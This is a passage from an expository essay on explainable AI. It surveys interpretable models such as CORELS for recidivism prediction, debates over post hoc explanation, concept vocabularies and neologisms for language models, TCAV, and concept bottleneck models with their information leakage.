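Rudin would avoid the problem of the 800 by using the rules themselves as the model. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can fully trust the explanation or the model behind it. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can read from the start.

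COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports similar accuracy for a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising a sum:

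> share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

The rule list is perfectly faithful, and a defendant can check his age and record against it. But a 19-year-old man cannot act on it, and, like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the list does not include a reason for its predictions.

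Whether readable models are less accurate depends on the data. Rudin says that the difference is often insignificant for tables with meaningful columns, and that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven such tables, using a score on which 1 is perfect. XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, beat the better of two traditional readable models by only 0.015 on two of the tables, but by 0.19 on another, the largest gap. XNNTab itself, a neural network that its designers present as fully interpretable, closed nearly all of that gap. But *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it.

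Finding a good readable model also takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at classification, and methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. Rudin concedes that readable models take extra effort but thinks that, in high-stakes settings, using a flawed model is worse.

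Her argument is less useful where no readable alternative exists. In the position paper she co-wrote, Moshkovitz and colleagues still prefer readable models where they are feasible, but accept that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models.

Readable models can also fail to help the people who use them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than others did, although the model was more accurate than they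 were. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it overpriced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment.

The participants were laypeople guessing prices, and an auditor who can study a formula for a week may get far more from it. The experiments weaken the assumption that readability alone leads to better decisions, but they do not justify unfaithful explanations. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. This seems a sensible minimum, because someone would have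 to try building a readable model.

### Three gaps in post hoc explanation

Afroogh and colleagues go further than Rudin and argue that giving end users post hoc explanations of complex models is a mistake in principle. They exempt readable models and tools for developers. Much of their case rests on three gaps.

- The *knowledge gap* lies between the measures that AI specialists use and the concepts of the reader's profession. A pathologist thinks in terms of tissue structure and official tumour classifications, and a heat map contains neither.
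- The *interpretation gap* lies between the explanation and what the model actually does. A radiologist may take a highlighted area for diseased tissue when the model responded to an invisible imaging artefact.
- The *validation gap* lies between correlations in the data and causes in the world. A model may link patients' income to how well a treatment works, which says nothing about the biology of the disease.

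They also present a paradox. If a simplified model explains the original completely, the original was never a black box. If it doesn't, they argue, somebody needs a third model to explain how the first two relate, then a fourth, and so on. But an incomplete explanation can be useful if people know where it fails, and the lender in the example above counted the 800 mismatches without a third model.

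*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) builds a reply on this idea. Science relies on simplified models all the time, and Oh argues that approximate explanations can be legitimate if researchers state their limits and test what follows from them. In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue and used post hoc methods to see what it responded to. The results drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers treated this as a hypothesis, measured the distances, and found that fat cells were closer to the islets in patients with diabetes. Oh restricts the defence to science, so it does not cover a patient who is given a wrong reason and cannot run a follow-up study to check it. Oh also admits that the defence offers no measurable standard for how approximate is too approximate.

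The gaps are better treated as problems to fix. A system can narrow the knowledge gap by using the reader's own concepts, as the melanoma program does. Engineers can narrow the interpretation gap by testing whether the stated reason changes the output. To address the validation gap, an explanation has to separate claims about the model, such as "The system lowered the dose because creatinine rose", from claims about the world, such as "Your kidneys have slowed down", which needs its own medical evidence.

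Afroogh and colleagues would instead have experts test and certify the outputs, much as doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. Certification is necessary, but a good average record doesn't reveal when the system has wrongly assumed something about a particular patient, and it gives that patient nothing specific to dispute.

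### A checklist

How strictly to apply each criterion depends on the reader and on how serious a mistake would be. The thresholds below are starting points for discussion, since no study has established them. The law may require more for some decisions. An explanation that fails the first check should not reach the doctor or the patient. It is safer to tell them that no reliable reason is available.

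| Check | Birdwatcher with a phone app | Engineer repairing the dosing system | Doctor setting the dose | Patient receiving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Holds up in a spot check of common species | Changing the named input changes the output in every case under investigation | Passes the same test on this patient's data | Gives the same reason as the doctor's version |
| Does this reader understand it? | Recognises the named features | Can reproduce the result | Can predict what a new test value would do | Can retell the reason |
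| Does it answer the question? | Why not the similar species? | Why this output on this record? | Why not 1,000 mg? | Why am I getting less? |
| Is it selective? | One or two features | All inputs, in searchable form | Only what could change the dose | One main cause |
| Is it sufficient? | Enough to take a second look | Includes missing data and default values | Includes every assumption that could change the dose | Includes the risk and what happens next |
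| Is it actionable? | Take a better photograph | Find the fault | Accept, test or overrule | Supply a missing fact |
| Is it open to challenge? | Optional | The engineer can correct the data or the code | The doctor can overrule it and record why | A named person answers before the next dose |

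## Choosing the vocabulary, and what to do when no word fits

Before a system can give reasons that its reader understands, somebody has to decide which concepts those reasons may use. The melanoma program has ten concepts, all from dermatology. The choice of concepts limits every later explanation. If the vancomycin system's vocabulary includes creatinine but not dialysis, its explanations can never mention dialysis, however much the dose depends on it.

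### Where the concepts can come from

Users are the natural people to ask because they know their own words, but they tend to list only what comes to mind, and a busy ward has little time for interviews. Experts can supply precise terms and label the examples that teach a system those terms, as the 14 dermatologists did, but a patient may not know what "radial lines" are. Documents such as treatment guidelines are easy to search and cover rare cases. They contain words without examples, so somebody has to show the system what each word looks like in the data. A language model can draft a list within minutes and reword it for patients or specialists. The draft will reflect what people usually write about the subject, so users should correct it before anyone uses it.

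Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that developers spread the effort by building a shared database of concepts for each field. For everyday things such as doors and cups, they expect existing object detectors to be enough, because people mostly agree on what to call them.

Labelled data sets supply both words and examples, so researchers usually take whatever set already exists. This is risky because the explanation can change with the set. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene-recognition network twice by the same method, changing only the labelled photographs. With the ADE20k collection, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. "Dog" was a top concept for a cornfield only with Pascal, where 12% of the photographs contain a dog, compared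 with 0.5% in ADE20k.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs that resemble the network's training data, and concepts that a network can learn more easily than the category they explain. Many concepts in use do not meet the second criterion. For example, toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door were all harder to recognise than a bathroom, so the network probably does not recognise bathrooms by identifying these things first.

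### Concepts that a machine finds for itself

A program can also search a network for recurring patterns and treat each one as a concept. Nobody has to label anything, and the patterns come from the model itself. But they may mean nothing to people. A network might treat fur, gravel and knitted wool alike because their textures affect it in the same way, and no ordinary word covers all three.

Researchers check for this with an intruder test. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked at sets of five images, four of which illustrated the same machine-found concept, and had to pick out the one that did not belong. In other questions, they had to name a concept in one or two words. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes the same test with highlighted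 passages of text. If people cannot find the intruder, or each of them suggests a different name, the concept is not ready to be used in an explanation. Passing the test does not establish what the concept represents, because people may see a common theme in the images while the network responds to something else in them.

### One word, two meanings

Even common words mean different things to different people. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians, with questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked a question again, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. From the answers, the researchers estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun's meaning are in use. For most questions,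 participants guessed that about two-thirds of other people would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

Two people who disagree about whales and penguins may still point at the same birds when they hear "finch", so the problem for explanations is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. In a second experiment, most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. An observable property is therefore a safer choice for a vocabulary than an evaluation. For example, "creatinine above 1.2" will cause fewer misunderstandings than "stable", the word that confused a user of Swartout's digitalis program.

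*Avoiding Conflict* discusses how speakers' command of a word varies with their expertise, and argues that they can often coordinate without fully agreeing on the concept. Designers therefore need agreement mainly on the cases that would change a decision. For example, they can ask several doctors which of a few borderline patients have stable kidney function.

Talking with a system may hide a difference in meaning instead of resolving it. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to work out with a chatbot what certain words meant in context. In one scenario, participants had to suggest a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The chatbot led them to accept that "good" meant "thrilling", then mentioned that the friend loved baking. Participants shifted their definitions towards the chatbot's suggestions, especially when it brought up the social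 situation. Such a shift is reasonable when the person has learned something relevant, such as a friend's love of baking, but a doctor who slowly adopts a system's meaning of "high risk" could stop noticing that colleagues mean something else.

### How many concepts people can handle

Some explanation methods draw on as many as 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can use, with 125 online workers who mostly knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs. One group marked which of 8 concepts were present in each photograph, and two other groups did the same with 16 and 32 concepts. The interface calculated a score for each of four scenes from their marks, and participants guessed which scene the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for a scene instead of concepts.

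| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that people found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' marks gave the right scene the highest score. With longer lists, participants took more time and overlooked more, but the predictions hardly changed.

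The researchers then showed participants how often explanations of different lengths matched the network and asked which length they preferred. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got only 6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32, though they expect that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists than these participants did. The limit is based on preferences among five options rather than a collapse in performance, and nobody did the prediction task with 64 concepts. Participants began to take longer and miss concepts with lists well below 32.

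Later work has treated the numbers as firmer than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls 32 a strict upper bound and cites 8 as the number that gave the highest accuracy, although 8 concepts beat 32 by only about one percentage point. Most of its own explanations use 8 or fewer, which is still sensible because long lists often add little. In an example from *Clarity* (2026), 13 concepts truly applied to a photograph of chaparral, a dry shrubland. One method selected 20 concepts and got 10 right, while another selected 54 and got 11 right. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that with several methods, adding concepts barely improved faithfulness or reduced it.

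These limits apply to what one person reads at a time, and the full vocabulary can be much larger. A hospital system may need hundreds of concepts to cover all its patients, but only four to explain a decision about one of them. *ConSim* (2025) describes vocabularies of up to 500 concepts, with each explanation showing only those that matter for the relevant categories or case. The study used language models in place of human readers, so it does not show how people would cope.

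### Noticing that a word is missing

Suppose two patients match on every concept the dosing system can name, but it recommends 750 mg for one and 1,000 mg for the other. No explanation in that vocabulary can account for the difference, so either a concept is missing or the system has grounded an existing one badly. Developers can search past cases for such pairs. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a system that detects a possible gap when it finds no explanation for a user's question. A method that always returns the best-scoring concepts on its list lacks this safeguard, which is probably why one gave "plaything" and "road" as its explanation for a hockey arena.

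Gaps in the vocabulary are harder to notice when a system uses its concepts to interpret what people do. If a caretaker always steers a delivery robot around a rug that lies beside a table, and the vocabulary includes "table" but not "rug", the robot may learn to avoid tables. Kambhampati and colleagues advise that a system should never become completely certain of such a conclusion.

The easiest remedy is to ask the user for the missing concept. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a procedure for cases where an action fails and the system can't name the reason. Suppose the robot could not climb a ramp. The robot shows the caretaker the failed attempt next to a successful one and asks what was present only in the success. The caretaker answers "dry surface". The robot then shows more successes, and if the ramp was wet in one of them, it asks for a different concept. It picks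 successes that closely resemble the failure, so that the caretaker has few differences to consider.

The robot still has to learn what a wet surface looks like to its sensors. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes how to find examples using a concept the system already knows. The caretaker explains that wet floors make the wheels slip, and the robot can already detect slipping. The robot tries actions until its wheels slip, then asks whether the floor was wet just before. The caretaker only has to confirm or reject likely examples. But both procedures require a person who can see the difference and has a word for it.

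### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people often have no word that fits a machine's concept. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word probably fits only loosely. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment in other ways too. A *neologism*, or new word, would remind them to check. It would also be short enough for regular use, and people could combine it with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat".

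One objection is that people can describe any concept in the words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions slow communication. Their concession weakens the "can't" in their title to something like "can't conveniently". Machine concepts are also not always alien to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without training on any human games.

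The researchers create a neologism by adding one word to a language model's vocabulary, freezing the rest of the model and adjusting only the numbers that represent the new word. They train it on prompts containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred answers more likely. If users leave it out of a prompt, the model behaves exactly as before.

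The "length" neologism replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Google's Gemma model never kept to these limits with "ensure", and did so much more often with the neologism. In the test of the "diversity" neologism, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the neologism, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have about a 69% chance, since 1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 0.69. With the neologism in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

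Both experiments teach a machine something for which people already have a word. Only the third experiment tries to learn a concept from the machine. To find out what Gemma rates as good, the researchers trained a word on pairs of answers that Gemma had rated high and low. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when they asked for "extremely not" good. Refusals were among the answers it had rated lowest. This is a real but small discovery about the model, and it can be stated in ordinary English.

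The follow-up studies have also mostly tested control. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. When the researchers replaced each new word in the prompt with the model's own long description of it in ordinary English, the description closed 83% of the gap. This supports the objection about existing words, at least for simple concepts. But another result supports the warning about familiar words. For a neologism that produced single-sentence answers, the model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on a second model, though no person would guess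 that it meant "brief".

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions. For short answers, both closed about 95% of the gap. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction closed 86% and the neologism 69%. With both neologisms in one prompt, the figure for child-friendliness dropped to 23%. New words therefore do not automatically combine as "house" and "boat" do, although Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, including words that they trained together. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a neologism to keep a bad trait out of a model. Developers train a word that stands for the trait, put it in the prompt during further training so that the model ties the trait to the word, and remove it before release, so users never see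 it. None of these experiments measured whether a new word helps an end user understand a decision.

A word meant for people also has to be easy to learn. *KoAGE* (2026), which tests how language models handle new Korean words, found that a single model given the component parts formed new words the same way people did in 82% of cases, mostly by joining or blending the parts. Simulated communities of models used more abbreviations, which give newcomers fewer clues to the meaning. Designers who let models name things should therefore ask for compounds.

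### Teaching people a concept without a name

Teaching does not always require a word. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a direction v in the network's internal states, using as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

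> v · (state on the chosen line) ≥ v · (state on the worse line), at every step

The direction stands for something that the better plan has more of. To keep only teachable concepts, the researchers tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

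Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

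In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Chess players have names for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen. The grandmaster had missed the combination of the two, and Schut and colleagues say that a short label would oversimplify it.

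With four participants and no control group, the study is a proof of concept. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for odd moves, although players at that level do so anyway. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) included a control group, but used an easier task. Each generation of players learned from the one before, and in some populations the first teachers included machines that had discovered a strategy of deliberately accepting losses. In the fourth generation after the machines, those populations still earned more than populations without machine teachers, and some players could explain the strategy in ordinary words.

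Teaching also has a clear test. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie called a program an *ultra-strong* learner if it could teach people what it had learned, a standard that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes for scientific AI. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns it into a subtraction:

> effect of the explanation = mean score after studying the explanation − mean score after studying examples alone

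The study found that explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for choosing what to ask next. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a dialogue instead, in which the model gives examples, quizzes the person to find gaps in their understanding, and then checks whether they can recognise the concept in new cases.

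This seems to conflict with Kambhampati and colleagues' demand that a system speak the user's language, but they also allow for systems that know more than we do and may have to teach us concepts, as tutoring software does. Whether to teach a new concept should depend on how often the reader will use it. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles, which is worthwhile for someone who plays chess for a living. A radiologist who reads scans with the same system every day might also gain from learning a new concept. A patient who receives one dose or an applicant who receives one refusal would not. They should get a description in words they already know, even if it is longer and rougher, and a statement of what it leaves out.

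### Showing an example instead

When a description would be too long, the system can show similar cases instead. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea from estate agents, who value a house by what similar houses sold for. They first watched 25 students estimate house prices, salaries or energy use using different kinds of explanation. Participants with technical backgrounds tended to appreciate a table of numerical factors, while less technical participants struggled with it and preferred concrete examples.

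In the main experiment, 330 lay participants estimated house prices or salaries. Those who saw plain examples were no more accurate than those who also saw the factors. Only one version clearly helped, and it adjusted each example step by step until it matched the case in question. For instance, a house that sold for $600,000 was larger than the one to be valued, so the first step subtracted $76,800 for living area. The next steps added $2,800 for condition and $44,800 for distance to the city centre, giving an adjusted price of about $571,000. Two or three examples worked best, and errors rose again with four.

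Even the plain examples came with named attributes such as living area and condition, so the experiment does not show that lay people do better without symbols. The less technical students preferred examples to abstract factors, but the gain in accuracy came from examples together with named changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a fairer test, because their example photographs came with no concepts. People predicted the network's answer nearly as well from these as from eight concepts, and took two-thirds of the time. The form of an explanation may matter less than either side assumes. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 participants received one of three formats, including rules and a visual display, and how demanding they found the task did not differ significantly between formats.

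Examples are most likely to work in place of words when the reader can see what the cases have in common. A dermatologist can compare a mole with photographs of three others without naming the pattern. A doctor who receives the charts of three similar patients on vancomycin, with forty values in each chart, cannot tell which similarity affected the dose unless the system names it.

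## Tying each symbol to what the model computes

After designers choose a vocabulary, they have to tie each of its concepts to something the model computes. The explanation "melanoma, because of grey patterns" contains two claims, that the photograph shows grey patterns and that those patterns raised the model's score for melanoma. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a model can contain information about a concept without using it.

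### Training a detector

The most direct way to ground a concept is to train a detector for it. Researchers collect examples that contain the concept and examples that do not, and a learning algorithm finds a rule that separates them. The detector can work on the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, or on the numbers inside an existing network, in which case it is called a *probe*.

A detector can do well in tests and still be wrong about half of the cases it flags. Take one with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning that it gives the right answer for 95% of cases with the concept and for 95% of cases without it. If the concept is present in 5% of cases, 2,000 cases will turn out like this on average:

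| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector output "present" | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Detector output "absent" | 5 | 1,805 | 1,810 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 95 of the 190 "present" results are correct, because the 1,900 cases without the concept produce 95 false alarms and the other 100 produce 95 correct detections. The detector is right in 95% of all cases, but so is a detector that always outputs "absent". Explanations mostly mention concepts that the detector has found, so the useful measure is *precision*, the share of "present" results that are correct. To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, this detector would need a specificity of about 99.4%. Developers should measure precision on cases where the concept is as rare as it will be in use, because the detector's precision would be 95% on a test set where half the cases contain the concept.

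Checking for more concepts produces more false alarms. If a program checked for ten concepts with these error rates, and the errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on 40% of moles that had none of the concepts. It would raise two or more, enough for a diagnosis under a rule like the melanoma program's, on about 9% of them.

A detector may also learn a different concept that usually accompanies the intended one. Most dialysis patients have high creatinine, so a detector for "on dialysis" might learn to recognise high creatinine instead. A test on ordinary records would hardly reveal this, because the two usually occur together there too. The developer has to collect cases where only one is present, such as patients with high creatinine who are not on dialysis, and measure the detector's error rate on them.

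### Testing whether the concept influences the output

Even a perfect probe establishes only that the information is somewhere in the network. A dosing network's internal numbers might reveal a patient's sex, for example, because sex correlates with weight, although the dose does not depend on it. *Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, is a method for measuring influence. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced it, uses the example of whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras:

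1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Thirty pictures of a concept were sometimes enough.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations (the numbers that its units produce) in one layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. The *concept activation vector*, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
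4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the network's zebra score would rise if its activations moved slightly in the direction v.

If f(x) stands for the activations that photograph x produces, and h for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score, then the sensitivity of the score to stripes is

> S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If the zebra score would rise for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. It ignores the size of each rise, so a high score can come from many tiny effects.

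Even a random set of photographs will produce a direction, so the researchers repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of a network.

They also tested the method on the networks from their saliency-map experiment with captioned photographs. To establish independently what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

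Correlated concepts are a problem here too, because the directions for concepts like "brown hair" and "black hair" overlap, and both may score highly when only one matters. One remedy is to train the classifier to distinguish the two concepts from each other instead of distinguishing one from random photographs. Researchers can also check what a direction represents by sorting unrelated pictures by how well they match it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, pinstripes came first, so the direction probably reflected business clothes.

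In a medical test, researchers used TCAV to examine a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. For mild cases, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. TCAV offers no way to do that, but a developer can use it to find what to fix. The score describes a whole class of images, so a doctor cannot use it to determine whether aneurysms affected one patient's grade.

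For a single image, a developer can remove the concept and observe the output. Elisha and colleagues blank out the region where a concept appears and compute

> influence = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before

If blanking out the blue eyes lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.80 to 0.60, their influence is 0.25 (0.20/0.80). Blanking out a region also removes everything else in it and leaves an unnatural hole, so it makes sense to blank out other regions of the same size for comparison.

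A set of concepts can influence an output and still leave out most of what determines it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a *completeness score* for this:

> completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best prediction from the concepts is right 80% of the time, completeness is 0.75. Leaving out one concept can reduce it to zero. For example, when two switches control the same light, knowing the position of only one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on.

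### Making the decision pass through the concepts

All these methods examine a network trained without concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* is instead trained to predict concepts from the input, then predict the output from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

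They trained the two halves in three ways. In *independent* training, the second half learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, it learns from the first half's predictions. In *joint* training, both halves learn together, and the developer chooses how heavily to weigh concept errors against output errors.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified, backgrounds swapped |
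|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and reduced it by a few percentage points on birds. For the last column, the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background in the training photographs, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Every model became much less accurate, but the bottleneck models' accuracy fell less. An attribute such as black wings belongs to many species, so it had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

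The main drawback is that somebody has to record the concepts for the training images. But the X-ray model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the standard network. Its concepts were also more accurate than those the researchers could recover by probing a standard network. On birds, the average concept error was about 3% for the bottleneck models and 9% for the probes.

The biggest advantage for an end user is being able to correct a concept. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that value, and the model recalculates the grade. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, correcting two concepts reduced the grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from recorded labels, mostly from a single radiologist, so a hurried user who sometimes makes mistakes might gain less.

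Corrections can also fail. In one joint model, training gave so little weight to the concepts that they no longer matched their names, and replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Even a model that predicts both the concepts and the output accurately may not respond well to corrections, so developers need to test them directly.

Some networks predict the concepts and the output side by side from the same image. Their screens can look just like a bottleneck model's, with a grade and a list of features, but changing "bone spur" to "absent" doesn't affect the grade. A hospital can ask a vendor to demonstrate such a change before buying the system.

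A successful correction still shows only how the model uses a concept. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis, but reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

### When a concept's score carries other information

Bottleneck models usually pass on a score such as 0.31 rather than a yes or no, and the exact number can contain information unrelated to the concept, a problem called *leakage*. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Without leakage, it could only have guessed and would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

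This was possible because the score depends on how much an image resembles a 4. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so small differences between scores can reveal a digit's shape. The leakage occurred even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so training the halves separately does not prevent it. Someone reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that being a 4 was evidence about digits that were never 4s. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a predicted score for "increased tremors" could likewise strongly indicate Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves were not strongly correlated with it in the data.

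In another experiment, the output depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck model had places for only two. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

Two tests reveal leakage. The first is to replace the scores with yes or no and measure accuracy again. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this with data in which the concepts were uninformative by design, and accuracy dropped from high to nearly chance. A large drop can also mean that the vocabulary lacks a concept the task needs. The second test is to predict one concept from the score of an unrelated one. The result should be close to 0.5, but in the three-concept experiment it was above 0.6 even when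 the model included all three concepts, and about 0.75 for the missing concept when the model included only two.

Switching permanently to yes-or-no concepts only partly solves the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image. Adding an unlabelled place for missing information did not work reliably either.

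*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes that leakage is always a fault. Real vocabularies are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete vocabulary will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, a strict bottleneck model identified 48% of birds correctly. A hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled numbers identified 73% and predicted the 22 attributes about as well. It also responded well to corrections, but only after training that penalised wrong outputs when all the named concepts had their true values. Without this training, large hybrids hardly responded to corrections at all.

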